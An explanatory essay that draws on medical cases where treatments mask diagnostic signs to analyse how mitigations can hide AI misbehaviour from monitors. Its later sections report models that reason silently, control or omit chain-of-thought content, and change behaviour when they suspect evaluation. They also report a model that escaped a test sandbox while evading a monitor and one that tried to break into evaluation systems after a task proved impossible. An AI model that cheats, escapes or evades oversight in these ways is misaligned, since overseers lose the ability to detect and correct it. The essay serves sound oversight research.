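*Comparison of Enoxaparin and Warfarin for Secondary Prevention of Cancer-Associated Stroke* measured the change in D-dimer levels in patients with cancer who had had a stroke. In 26 patients on enoxaparin, a form of heparin, the median level fell from 17.06 to 3.88 µg/mL after a median of eight days. In 26 patients on warfarin, an older anticoagulant, it barely changed, from 17.78 to 17.42. Warfarin takes several days to reach its full effect, which may explain part of the difference. In *Potential use of D-dimer measurement in patients treated with oral anticoagulant*, Ombandza-Moussa, Samama and colleagues (2003) studied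 people who had previously had a clot. D-dimer averaged 197 ng/mL in those still taking oral anticoagulants and 399 ng/mL in those who had stopped.

Even after eight days of enoxaparin, most patients in the stroke study had D-dimer levels far above 0.5 µg/mL, the usual cut-off for ruling out a clot. Other markers fall faster. *New Combinational Assay Using Soluble Fibrin and D-Dimer Determinations* reports daily measurements in patients on heparin. D-dimer did not return to normal within the first eight days, but soluble fibrin, which appears earlier in clotting and has a half-life of two to six hours, was normal or close to it after one day. A doctor who tests only soluble fibrin on the second day could therefore miss a clot that D-dimer could still reveal.

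The lower D-dimer is partly good news, because the patient is forming less clot. It is misleading only when a doctor uses it to decide whether the patient had a clot last week. A high level during treatment can still be informative. In the stroke study, seven of the nine patients who had another stroke had a D-dimer of at least 10 µg/mL at the time.

European cardiology guidelines still advise starting an anticoagulant such as heparin at once if a clot in the lung is reasonably likely, because another clot could be fatal while the patient waits for a scan. A few hours of treatment do little to spoil the scan, which shows the blocked vessel itself. Heparin keeps the clot from growing, but the body takes days or weeks to dissolve it.

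These patients lose little from a weakened D-dimer test either. According to *Why D-dimer tests cannot be used to exclude venous thromboembolism in patients*, no version of the test can rule out a clot when the doctor thinks one is likely. Suppose the test detects 95% of clots and correctly clears 60% of people without one. If 10 of 100 patients have a clot, about 1% of those who test negative still have one. If 60 of 100 have a clot, the figure is 11%, which is too high to send a patient home.

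### A test that different drugs push in opposite directions

Direct oral anticoagulants, such as rivaroxaban, apixaban and dabigatran, interfere with the search for the cause of repeated clots. One possible cause is lupus anticoagulant, an antibody that, despite its name, makes clots more likely in the body, although it slows clotting in a test tube. Laboratories usually trigger clotting with diluted snake venom and measure how long it takes, then repeat the test with extra phospholipid, the fatty material that the antibody interferes with. If the antibody caused the delay, the extra phospholipid shortens it. The laboratory divides the first time by the second, and a ratio above roughly 1.2 counts as positive.

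The drugs also slow clotting. Reda, Brügelmann and colleagues (2020), in *Functional lupus anticoagulant testing in a large retrospective cohort of thrombosis patients*, analysed 3,147 patients and found an abnormal venom test in 88% of those taking rivaroxaban. According to *Testing for the lupus anticoagulant*, rivaroxaban and dabigatran lengthen the test's first clotting time more than its second, which raises the ratio of the two and can produce a false positive. In Australasian data, apixaban did the opposite. Suppose a patient with the antibody has clotting times of 60 and 45 seconds, a ratio of 1.33. If apixaban lengthens them to 66 and 58 seconds, the ratio drops to 1.14 and the antibody goes undetected. Other laboratories have reported false positives with apixaban, so a doctor can't predict the direction of the error.

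Measuring the amount of drug in the blood doesn't solve the problem. Reda and colleagues found a correlation of 0.30 between the rivaroxaban level and the test ratio, so a straight-line adjustment would account for about 9% of the variation. They found no correlation for apixaban.

Doctors therefore try to avoid the interference instead of correcting for it.

| Option | How it works | Main weakness |
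|---|---|---|
| Sample first | Draw blood before the first dose | Diagnosis needs a second positive test at least 12 weeks later, when most patients are on treatment |
| Wait | Stop the drug for two or three days, or test just before the next dose | The patient may form a clot, and drug levels before a dose vary widely |
| Neutralise | Add a product that soaks up the drug to the blood sample | Some of the drug's effect may remain |
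| Use another test | Measure related antibodies directly, or use a venom that the drug affects less | A test for related antibodies can miss a patient who has only lupus anticoagulant |

*Evaluation of the DOAC-Stop® Procedure to Overcome the Effect of DOACs* supports neutralising the drug in the sample and notes that patients may forget to stop taking it, or choose not to. *Recent Advances in Anticoagulant Treatment of Immune Thrombosis* cautions that three days without the drug may be unsafe unless the patient gets heparin. Neutralising is attractive because the laboratory treats the sample and leaves the patient's treatment alone. However, *Novel Ex Vivo DOAC Removal Methods Reduce Interference in Lupus Anticoagulant Testing* reports that the usual product, which contains activated charcoal, does not fully remove the drug's effect in every patient's sample.

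### Blaming the drug for a real sign

Knowing that a drug alters signals can lead to the opposite mistake. People on anticoagulants bleed more easily, so a doctor who finds blood in their urine may blame the drug and look no further. The American Urological Association's guideline on microscopic blood in the urine advises doctors to evaluate these patients as they would any others. The bleeding still has a source, which may be a small tumour that the drug has caused to bleed sooner.

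Eikelboom and colleagues (2019) tested this reasoning with data from COMPASS, a trial of rivaroxaban and aspirin in 27,395 people with diseased arteries. Over about two years, doctors diagnosed urinary cancer in 14.2% of participants who had urinary bleeding and 0.2% of those who didn't. For gut bleeding and gut cancer, the figures were 7.4% and 0.5%. Bleeding leads to investigations, so doctors might have found some of these cancers later anyway. Everyone in the trial took at least one drug that impairs clotting, so the comparison can't show that the drugs exposed tumours earlier.

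About one in seven participants with urinary bleeding had a urinary cancer diagnosis by the end of the study. That chance of a treatable cancer is far too high to ignore, so investigating the bleeding was worthwhile. Doctors may need to check a sign in every patient even when it is a side effect in most.

### Doubling a PSA result

Drugs for an enlarged prostate come closest to allowing a simple correction. Finasteride and dutasteride shrink the prostate by blocking the production of a potent form of testosterone. They also roughly halve the blood level of PSA, a protein doctors use to screen for prostate cancer, so a cancer can grow while the PSA result looks normal. *Rates of False-Negative Screening in Prostate Specific Antigen* describes the usual correction, doubling the result, and notes that some clinicians don't make it, possibly because they don't know about the effect.

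Suppose a man has a PSA of 3.0 ng/mL before he starts finasteride, and his doctor refers patients for further tests above 4.0. The drug roughly halves PSA, so his level should settle at about 1.5. Three years later it is 2.8. The raw reading is below the threshold and even below his starting level, but doubling it to correct for the drug gives 5.6, which is high enough for a referral.

The factor of two is approximate, but it is accurate enough for this decision. If the drug lowered his PSA by anything from 40% to 60%, his level without it would be between 4.7 and 7.0. A reading of 2.1 would be harder to act on, since the corrected value could be anywhere from 3.5 to 5.3. The drug takes months to have its full effect, so doubling a result after only a few weeks would overestimate the untreated level. According to the prescribing information for finasteride, doctors should also look into any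 confirmed rise from a patient's lowest level on the drug, even if the result is still in the normal range.

### Delayed diagnosis and deaths among men on these drugs

*Association of treatment with 5-reductase inhibitors with time to diagnosis and mortality* (Sarkar, Parsons and colleagues, 2019) covers 80,875 American veterans diagnosed with prostate cancer in ordinary practice between 2001 and 2015. According to CancerNetwork's *5-ARIs for Benign Prostatic Hyperplasia Can Lead to Delayed Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, 8,587 of them had taken one of these drugs for at least a year before diagnosis, for a median of 4.85 years.

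UC San Diego Health's *Men Taking Medications for Enlarged Prostate Face Delays in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2019) reports that men on the drugs were diagnosed 3.6 years after their first raised PSA, compared with 1.4 years for the others. At diagnosis, the cancer had spread to distant parts of the body in 6.7% of the men on the drugs and 2.9% of the others, according to the abstract reproduced by cancer.fr (2019). After adjusting for other differences, Sarkar and colleagues found a hazard ratio of 1.39 for death from prostate cancer (95% confidence interval 1.27 to 1.52) and 1.10 for death from any cause (1.05 to 1.15).

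The researchers attribute the harm to doctors' failure to correct the PSA results. In their later paper, *Association of Treatment With 5α-Reductase Inhibitors and Prostate Cancer Mortality* (2019), Kumar, Nalawade and colleagues wrote that the harm was "presumably" due to misinterpreted values. Healio's *5-alpha-reductase inhibitors delay prostate cancer diagnosis, worsen outcomes* (2019) quotes them as saying that randomized trials have shown that PSA screening works in men on these drugs if doctors adjust the level.

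But men take these drugs for an enlarged prostate, which itself raises PSA. A doctor who already had this harmless explanation for a raised result might have waited longer to investigate, even if the drug had not lowered the next result.

The study also included only men with a cancer diagnosis, and the drugs may change who gets one. Busato (2020), in *Use of 5α-reductase inhibitor and delay in prostate cancer diagnosis and treatment*, describes a trial of 18,000 men in which those on finasteride had a 25% lower risk of a prostate cancer diagnosis than those on placebo. Suppose 100 men would develop cancer without the drug, 20 of them with an aggressive form. If the drug prevents 25 of the milder cancers and none of the aggressive ones, 20 of the remaining 75 cancers are aggressive, or 27%. The risk of death per diagnosed patient could then rise by a third, even though the drug made no one's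 cancer more dangerous. This could explain much of the difference in mortality, but not, by itself, why diagnosis took two years longer.

Other studies found no increase in deaths. *5-α Reductase Inhibitors and Prostate Cancer Mortality* (Hamilton, Chavarriaga and colleagues, 2024) found no association between the drugs and death from prostate cancer or from any cause among 19,938 patients. The ASCO Post's *Does Treatment With 5α-Reductase Inhibitors Impact the Risk of Dying* reports that a Swedish study by Björnebo and colleagues, which started with men who had no diagnosis, linked longer use to fewer deaths from prostate cancer. Starting before diagnosis is better for judging the drug's overall effect, because it also counts any cancers the drug prevents. The delay found among American veterans is reasonably good evidence that masking affected care, but whether it caused deaths remains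 uncertain. Doctors have no reason to wait for that answer before doubling PSA readings to correct for the drug, since doing so takes almost no effort.

### Looking for an equivalent of doubling in AI

A developer who knew that a mitigation had halved a monitor's sensitivity could correct for it just as easily, by taking the number of true cases the monitor found and doubling it. This would work only if the developer had measured the loss and it stayed about the same when the model, the task or the instructions changed, and recent evidence suggests that it doesn't.

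OpenAI's November 2026 study of the model lifecycle linked better text prediction to silent reasoning, and reinforcement learning to control over the chain of thought (CoT). It concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. But its measures of these two abilities describe what a model could leave out of its CoT, and neither measures the share of misbehaviour that a monitor would miss.

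The effect of training isn't always in the same direction. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that each combine a problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. The 13 models tested complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. In one small model, reinforcement learning on mathematics cut compliance more than tenfold, whereas the later study found that reinforcement learning can raise it. Both results can be right because the studies covered different training, but a developer can't assume which way to adjust a reading.

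A developer may also lack a baseline measurement. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control its reasoning better than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the CoT-Control evaluation did not yet exist.

Perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text, looks like a better basis for a correction. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity are consistently better at reasoning silently. But forecasts of that ability have already failed badly. Using data up to April 2026, researchers predicted that by 2028 models might exceed a seven-minute time horizon without written reasoning, meaning they could solve half of the tasks that take a person seven minutes. Their follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s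 no-CoT Time Horizon*, estimates that the horizon for OpenAI's September 2026 model is probably 15 to 40 minutes. Astra reportedly uses a looped design, which passes information through the same layers several times before the model writes anything. A correction based on older designs would have been far too small.

According to OpenAI's model card, as quoted by The Stack, Astra was significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. A developer therefore couldn't fix the problem just by comparing outputs of similar length.

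### What UK AISI found weakening

Testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) supports this. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises the December report by Taylor and colleagues, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the report's main figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the tested models was problems that would take the student about six minutes.

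Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The result shows that models can omit content when instructed, but AISI gave no figures on how often they do so in normal use.

In another test, researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor had access only to their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The researchers tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off.

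The 45% is the share of attempts in which the model both escaped and avoided an alert, not the monitor's miss rate. A model could therefore raise the figure by getting better at escaping, even if the monitor worked as well as before. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a long chain of reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

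Some models also respond to the monitoring itself. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored. A man's PSA level does not depend on whether he knows his doctor will test it. If a model's reasoning changes when the model knows it is being tested, a correction measured in an announced test may be wrong for ordinary use.

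### Influences that never reach the reasoning text

A monitor can also miss an influence that the model isn't trying to hide. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) gave seven reasoning models tasks such as choosing a flight, rating a job candidate or picking a software library. They ran each task with and without an irrelevant detail, such as a passing remark that one airline had drawn criticism over its labour practices. Comparing the runs showed whether the detail had changed the model's behaviour, regardless of what was in its reasoning.

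In one version the detail was an aside, and in the other the user told the model to act on it and conceal having done so. A monitor based on GPT-5 read the reasoning and was told which detail to look for. When the models were told to conceal their use of the detail, the monitor detected 60% to 94% of the changes in behaviour, because the models often mentioned the instructions in their reasoning. When the detail was only an aside, detection fell by 41 to 46 percentage points in two of the four kinds of task and by 11 points in a third, but stayed high in the coding tasks.

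Duzan and Stickland then added system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) that might plausibly reduce bias. One told the model to base its choice on practical factors such as price and timing. In the two-way choices, such prompts cut detection from 16% to as low as 5%, but the irrelevant details still influenced the models. This is a fairly clear case of symptom masking, because the developer would see fewer signs of bias in the reasoning and might conclude that the instruction had worked.

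A developer might also approve the prompt after testing it only on cases of deliberate concealment. The same prompts made little difference when the user had told the model to conceal the influence, so such a test would have shown almost no masking.

Suppose a monitor correctly flags 10 choices out of 1,000. That implies about 63 influenced choices if its sensitivity is 16%, or 200 if it is 5%. When Duzan and Stickland scattered the detail across several facts that the model had to connect by reasoning, detection in this kind of task rose to 51%, which would imply only about 20. A correction factor measured on one version of the task could therefore be off by up to ten times on another.

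The experiment has limits. The monitor read only summaries of the Claude models' reasoning, because Anthropic's interface did not supply the full text. Many of the choices were minor, and some of the influences may have been simple enough for the models to take into account without written reasoning. The results are therefore relevant to small biases in hiring or medical decisions, but they are a poor guide to misbehaviour that requires long planning.

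Doctors' alternatives to correcting an altered test result sometimes work for AI systems too. A developer can remove a system prompt and run the same task again, which is like stopping a drug for a few days but without the risk to a patient. If the mitigation was trained into the model, the developer needs an earlier checkpoint to do this.

Further training might act more like the charcoal. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that was informative about their own outputs. This improved monitorability in all three models they tested, whose reasoning had become less monitorable in different ways, including through training against a monitor. But text that predicts an answer can still give the wrong reason for it. A model could write at length about price and timing, choose accordingly, and never mention the remark about labour practices. The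 extra training also changes the model itself, whereas the charcoal treats only the blood sample.

If no correction is reliable, a developer can at least treat a count as incomplete. AISI tested a cheating monitor on cases of cheating that people had already identified, to estimate how many it missed, and then reported the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

### Alerts that persist after a mitigation

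Mitigations can cause false alarms as well as suppress real ones. If a developer trains a model to think about safety rules, its reasoning may mention deception more often and set off a monitor that looks for the word. After seeing a few such alerts, people may start to dismiss the rest, as a doctor might dismiss blood in the urine as an effect of an anticoagulant.

AISI set up a test of hacking skills incorrectly, which made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This triggered a security alert but caused no damage. The attempt was real, although the alert would have been easy to dismiss because the faulty setup partly explains why the model was looking for another way to succeed. A model might do the same whenever a task turns out to be impossible.

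Before blaming a mitigation for an alert, a developer needs to know how often the treated model triggers that alert during honest work. If 10 alerts are expected at that rate and 30 appear, the mitigation's side effect doesn't account for about 20 of them. Even if only 10 appear, a few could be genuine, so someone should read each one if a missed case could do serious harm.

Some alerts deserve investigation however often alerts usually occur. A change in writing style can't account for a model running code outside its permitted systems. If the mitigation normally reduces a monitor's alerts, an alert that still occurs is more worrying than it would have been before the mitigation, much as a rising PSA level is more worrying in a patient taking finasteride. If the same behaviour appears when the developer removes the mitigation and repeats the task, the mitigation can't be its only cause.

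Developers can investigate without stopping the model every time. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes successive layers of monitoring: probes that read internal activations, an AI reviewer, an investigating agent and, finally, a human response. A developer with a system like this can send a doubtful alert to the next layer, where a reviewer can compare the model's explanation with the record of what it did.

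## Adding a signal that the treatment does not touch

A doctor who can't correct for a treatment's effect on a sign can look for evidence the treatment doesn't affect. Morphine may make an abdomen less tender, but it doesn't change how an inflamed appendix looks on a CT scan. If doctors use the scan to decide who has an operation, the reduced tenderness matters much less.

### How far a CT scan makes up for a masked sign

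Cochrane's *How accurate is computed tomography for the diagnosis of acute appendicitis* combines 64 studies of adults. The studies included 10,280 people, according to Käypä hoito's *Computed tomography for diagnosis of acute appendicitis in adults*, and in the median study 43% had appendicitis. CT detected 95% of cases and correctly cleared 94% of people without the disease. In a group of 100 patients with 43 cases of appendicitis, CT would find about 41 of the cases and raise three or four false alarms. A patient with a negative scan would still have about a 4% chance of appendicitis. Many of the studies had weak methods, so these figures may somewhat overstate CT's accuracy.

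A scan can help only the patients who get one. Suppose 40 of 100 patients have appendicitis, and doctors scan only those whose examination is suspicious. If the examination detects 90% of cases, 36 of the sick patients get a scan, which finds 34 of them. If an opioid lowers the examination's sensitivity to 80%, only 32 get a scan, which finds 30. The opioid causes four more missed cases, although the scan works as well as before. If doctors scan all 100 patients, they find 38 cases with or without the opioid.

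The physicians in the Bronx trial by Gallagher and colleagues made their diagnoses without scans, so scans can't explain the trial's reassuring result. Trials that counted treatment errors are harder to interpret, because a surgeon may learn from a scan that the examination was misleading before it causes harm. A low error rate in those trials may partly reflect the scan.

*Opioids for Acute Abdominal Pain* suggests that doctors may use scans much more often now than in the earlier trials, so a hospital with a scanner has more protection against a masked sign than those trials reflect. An urgent care clinic without a scanner has less protection. If its staff give an opioid and then send the patient to hospital, the triage nurse, emergency physician and surgeon will all examine the patient only after the drug. The clinic's doctor can reduce this risk by telling the surgeon what the abdomen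 felt like on examination before the drug. The trials took place in hospitals, so they don't show whether opioids given in a clinic lead to more errors.

### Measuring carbon dioxide when oxygen hides failing breathing

Sedatives can slow or stop a patient's breathing. Staff usually watch for this with a pulse oximeter, a clip on the finger that estimates how much oxygen the blood carries. Many also give the patient extra oxygen, which can keep the reading normal while breathing fails.

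A standard equation explains why. At sea level, the pressure of oxygen in the lungs, in millimetres of mercury (mmHg), is roughly

*713 × F − C / 0.8*,

where *F* is the share of oxygen in the gas the patient inhales and *C* is the pressure of carbon dioxide in the blood, normally about 40. Room air is 21% oxygen, which gives a pressure of 100. If the patient's breathing falls by half and stays there, carbon dioxide rises to about 80 and the oxygen pressure drops to 50. The oximeter then reads about 85% or lower, which is below the usual alarm setting of 90%. If the patient is inhaling 30% oxygen, the same fall in breathing leaves the pressure at 114, and the oximeter still gives a normal reading.

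A capnograph measures the carbon dioxide in each breath. When breathing stops, its trace goes flat, however much oxygen the patient is getting. Green, Roback and colleagues (2026), in *Unscheduled Procedural Sedation Multidisciplinary Delphi Consensus Guidelines, Part 2*, recommend using a capnograph routinely where feasible and describe it as the only device that promptly detects when breathing is failing in a patient on extra oxygen. *Respiratory Depression in Non-Operating Room Anesthesia* cites a study in which capnography detected every pause in breathing, even though the patients received varying amounts of oxygen.

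A capnograph is less useful when supplemental oxygen isn't masking anything. In *Microstream capnography during conscious sedation with midazolam for oral surgery*, Brady, Iohom and colleagues (2017) monitored 190 dental patients breathing room air with capnographs, and let staff see the screen for about half of them, chosen at random. Blood oxygen fell to 94% or lower in 34.4% of patients whose staff could see the screen and 39.2% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the rate, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

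Staff who could see the capnograph screen told more patients to take a breath (54 of 93, compared with 38 of 97), and in 37 of those 54 cases they did so because of the capnograph. The extra signal led to more interventions without clearly preventing low oxygen. By contrast, Brady and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which staff were 17.6 times more likely to detect weakened breathing when they had capnography. Many of those studies used deeper sedation and gave oxygen routinely.

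Another option is to give no extra oxygen, so that the oximeter stays informative. Green and colleagues consider extra oxygen optional, partly because a study of 85,599 sedations in children found no link between its use and the need for rescue treatment. However, Guideline Central's *Moderate Procedural Sedation and Analgesia* advises giving extra oxygen during moderate sedation.

Capnography can also be misleading, because a signal that one treatment does not affect may be affected by another. During an endoscopy, for example, doctors may pump carbon dioxide into the gut to get a better view, and some of it can raise the reading.

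### Nerve blocks and compartment syndrome

An anaesthetist can numb a broken leg by injecting local anaesthetic around its nerves. This nerve block relieves pain well, but it may hide acute compartment syndrome, a dangerous rise in pressure inside the limb that develops after about 4% to 5% of shinbone fractures. The leg muscles sit in compartments with walls that barely stretch, so when an injured muscle swells, the pressure rises and squeezes the small blood vessels. The muscle then runs short of oxygen and swells more.

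Surgeons treat acute compartment syndrome by cutting the compartment open. *The Impact of Regional Anesthesia in Masking Acute Compartment Syndrome* (Hilber, Dodi and colleagues, 2024) cites a report in which 88% of patients did well when surgeons operated within 6 hours of the diagnosis, but only 15% did when they operated after 12 hours. The earliest warning is often pain that seems too severe for the injury, and a nerve block might remove that sign.

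*Regional analgesia for lower leg trauma*, a 2021 guideline by Nathanson, Harrop-Griffiths and colleagues for the UK's Association of Anaesthetists, advises against dense blocks that last much longer than the operation. Weaker solutions leave some feeling in the limb, so severe new pain can break through. For children, the guideline also cites European and American advice to use 0.1% to 0.25% solutions of bupivacaine or ropivacaine for a single injection and 0.1% for a continuous one.

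The guideline panel found no convincing evidence that low-concentration blocks delay the diagnosis, provided that trained staff check the patient at set intervals. The British Orthopaedic Association's *Diagnosis and Management of Compartment Syndrome of the Extremities* (2014), updated in July 2025, calls for hourly checks of patients at risk and for clear hospital guidance on patients whom staff can't assess properly because of a block.

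Doctors can measure the pressure inside the muscle with a needle or catheter, and a block doesn't hide that pressure. They compare the result with the patient's diastolic blood pressure, the lower of the two numbers in a blood pressure reading. A gap of less than 30 mmHg indicates increased risk. Nathanson and colleagues cite an estimate that continuous measurement detects 94% of cases and correctly clears 98% of patients without the condition. If 50 of 1,000 patients developed it, monitoring would find 47 of them and raise 19 false alarms, so about seven in ten alarms would be real.

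The result also depends on the equipment. A simple needle can overestimate the pressure by up to 18 mmHg. A patient with a diastolic pressure of 70 and a true muscle pressure of 35 has a safe gap of 35, but an 18 mmHg overestimate would make the gap look like 17 and could lead to an unnecessary operation.

The evidence that pain breaks through a block comes from case reports, as there are no randomized trials. Hilber and colleagues found six reports of compartment syndrome in injured patients with a block and concluded that breakthrough pain was a good warning in five. That conclusion seems generous. In one of the six, a 28-year-old man complained of altered feeling in his foot, and the staff attributed it to the block. Forty-eight hours later, surgeons found dead muscle. The case description doesn't mention severe pain. Hilber and colleagues argue that a block at the thigh could not have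 caused the symptoms in his foot, so they don't count this as a delay due to the block. But the staff did dismiss a real sign because they knew he had a block.

Two of the other patients had severe pain even though the limb was completely numb and they could not move it. This suggests that patients can feel the pain of compartment syndrome even with a dense block, though six reports can't show how often this happens.

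Staff can also overlook a sign that the treatment leaves intact. Hilber and colleagues describe a review of 23 cases in which doctors had blamed a continuous epidural, a block given near the spine, for hiding compartment syndrome. About 90% of the patients showed the classic symptoms, but nobody recognised the symptoms in time.

### A genetic test for sepsis

Antibiotics stop bacteria from growing in a blood culture, but a genetic test looks for bacterial DNA and doesn't need live bacteria. *PCR-based Sepsis@Quick test is superior in comparison with blood culture* compared the two methods in 144 patients with sepsis at a hospital in Hanoi. The genetic test gave results in 4 hours instead of 48.

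| Test | Positive without earlier antibiotics | Positive after antibiotics |
|---|---|---|
| Blood culture | 27 of 63 (42.9%) | 22 of 81 (27.2%) |
| Genetic test | 36 of 63 (57.1%) | 47 of 81 (58.0%) |

The published rate for the genetic test after antibiotics is 69.1%, but the study's own counts give 58.0%. The difference between treated and untreated patients was not statistically significant, although the confidence interval is wide. Given a rate of 57.1% in untreated patients, the interval for treated patients runs from about 41% to 73%. Antibiotics could therefore have lowered the genetic test's rate about as much as they lowered the rate for cultures.

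More positive results don't necessarily make a test more accurate. A test that came back positive for a random 58% of patients would also give more positive results than the cultures did, and antibiotics would not affect it. The genetic test was clearly better than chance, because it was positive in 43 of the 49 patients with a positive culture, and a random test would have been positive in only about 28 of them. But it missed the other six, some probably because it doesn't cover every species.

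Another 40 patients were positive on the genetic test alone. They may have had infections that the cultures missed, or the test may have picked up contamination or DNA from bacteria that the antibiotics had already killed. The study had no independent way to tell which. Every patient had sepsis, so the study also couldn't measure how often the test is positive in people without an infection.

The researchers, who developed the kit, also report that patients with a positive genetic test were less likely to die than those with a negative one (37% compared with 54%), and they credit the test with reducing mortality. But the patients with a negative test were more likely to be on a ventilator or to have a weakened immune system, so they may have been sicker to begin with.

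### Five sources of evidence about an AI model

Oxygen doesn't change how a capnograph works, and a nerve block doesn't change how a pressure gauge works. AI developers have a harder time finding a signal this independent of the treatment, because most of the evidence about a model comes from the same network that training changes.

In *Loss of Oversight*, an AISI report published in May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues examine five sources of oversight signal: behaviour, chain of thought, internal activations and circuits, memory, and honesty training. Circuits are groups of connected parts in a network that carry out a particular computation. Honesty training teaches a model to report its own misconduct. The researchers interviewed 25 experts and concluded that the foundations of current oversight will probably erode unless developers act.

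Before relying on one of these sources, a developer needs to ask whether the mitigation also changes it. The table gives the likely answers for training the model not to write plans to cheat in its CoT and for cutting off its internet access.

| Source of signal | Training against plans to cheat in the CoT | Cutting off internet access |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The model may cheat less, or cheat in ways that are harder to see | Some harmful actions become impossible, but logs can still record attempts |
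| Chain of thought | Changes directly | Changes if the model notices the restriction |
| Internal activations and circuits | May change, because training alters the network | The network stays the same, but activations vary with what the model reads |
| Memory | The model may leave the same plans out of its notes | Little direct effect |
| Honesty training | The model may leave the same plans out of its reports | Little direct effect |

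Training could affect all five sources, so none is as independent of training as a CT scan is of morphine. Cutting off a model's internet access is more like a splint than a drug, because it doesn't change the neural network. If a developer can reduce harm equally by training the model or by restricting its access, the restriction is less likely to spoil the evidence.

After training, the most independent evidence is usually a record that the model doesn't write, such as a hidden test of its code or a server's log of its connections. The model can change these records only by acting differently or by tampering with them. However, Jordan Taylor, the report's lead author, describes monitoring actions alone as a floor that works best when harmful actions are obviously incriminating. A log may show that a model deleted a file, but not whether it did so to hide something.

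Behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than behaviour in ordinary use if the model can tell the two apart. According to AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, frontier models are getting better at recognising tests and adjusting their behaviour. A mitigation could worsen this problem if it involves training the model on tasks that look like the tests.

Memory is easy to check now because AI systems store most of it as text. Future systems may store it as lists of numbers that people can't read, or keep updating the network during use. In the second case, a monitor that worked at release might be reading a different model a month later.

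Honesty training can lead a model to confess what it did wrong. Experts disagree about whether this honesty would carry over from training to real use. A confession also comes from the model whose honesty is in doubt, so it is more like a patient's own account than a scan. It is most useful when it reveals something that a log can confirm.

Taylor and the other AISI researchers advise developers to keep the most informative and fragile signals out of training and use them as an independent check. They add that these signals should be unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the ones used in training. For example, a developer who trains a model against a CoT monitor would gain little by holding back a second monitor that reads the same text.

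### What internal activations can add

A model's internal activations can reveal something that its answers don't, as in the tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 described earlier. That evidence was stronger than a correlation, because when the researchers changed the activations, the behaviour changed too.

A developer can use the same idea to check whether a mitigation hides misbehaviour. Suppose that a text monitor and a probe each detect plans to cheat in 20% of transcripts. The developer then penalises such plans in the chain of thought. If the text monitor now flags 2% of transcripts and the probe still flags 18%, the model has probably stopped writing the plans down but still makes them.

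If both fall to 2%, the result is harder to interpret. The plans may be gone, or training may have changed the activations so that the old probe no longer detects the plans. The developer could train a new probe on the treated model, but that requires examples of the treated model planning to cheat. A hidden test of the model's actions would help in either case.

Probes can also fail for mundane reasons. Zhou and Tao's probe failed when it read the activations at the wrong position. Developers already use simple probes in some products, but Taylor considers the more advanced methods too immature for most safety-critical uses. Taylor thinks researchers can usually find a hidden goal that a model is aware of, either by reading its activations or by writing the start of its answer and letting it continue. Problems that the model isn't aware of are much harder to find. One example is a backdoor,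 which is a behaviour that appears only after a specific trigger. A probe for deliberate deception would not help if the model does not intend to deceive.

### When safeguards fail together

If two monitors each miss 10% of misbehaviour and their misses are independent, both miss 1%. If they always miss the same cases, both miss 10%, so the second monitor adds nothing. In general, when two monitors have the same miss rate *q*, the share that both miss is

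*q² + r × q × (1 − q)*,

where *r* is the correlation between their misses. With *q* at 10%, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 1.9%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5%.

A mitigation can increase this correlation without raising either monitor's miss rate. Before the mitigation, a text monitor and a probe might each miss 100 of 1,000 cases of misbehaviour, with only 10 missed by both. Afterwards, they might both miss the same 100. A developer who tested the monitors separately would see no change, although ten times as many cases would now escape both. The trial design described earlier should therefore also compare joint misses between the treated and untreated models.

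Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated. Even a rare shared weakness can account for most of the risk. If one condition that defeats all ten safeguards arises in 1% of cases, the total risk is at least 1%, and adding more safeguards with the same weakness cannot bring it lower.

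A less reliable monitor can be the better addition if the cases it misses overlap less with those the existing monitor misses. Suppose a developer has a monitor that misses 10% of misbehaviour and can add one of two others. The first candidate misses only 5%, but the existing monitor misses all of those cases too, so 5% would still go undetected. The second candidate misses 20%, but independently of the existing monitor, so only 2% would go undetected.

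Dung and Mai checked seven AI safety methods against seven conditions that could defeat them, to find out which methods might fail together. The cheap, widely used methods that train a model on human or AI feedback shared most of their weaknesses. Methods that read or change a model's internal representations had a different pattern of weaknesses, although early deception by the model could still defeat them. Training a model with these methods might also teach it to deceive more effectively. Six of the seven methods depended on the model applying its safety training correctly in new situations.

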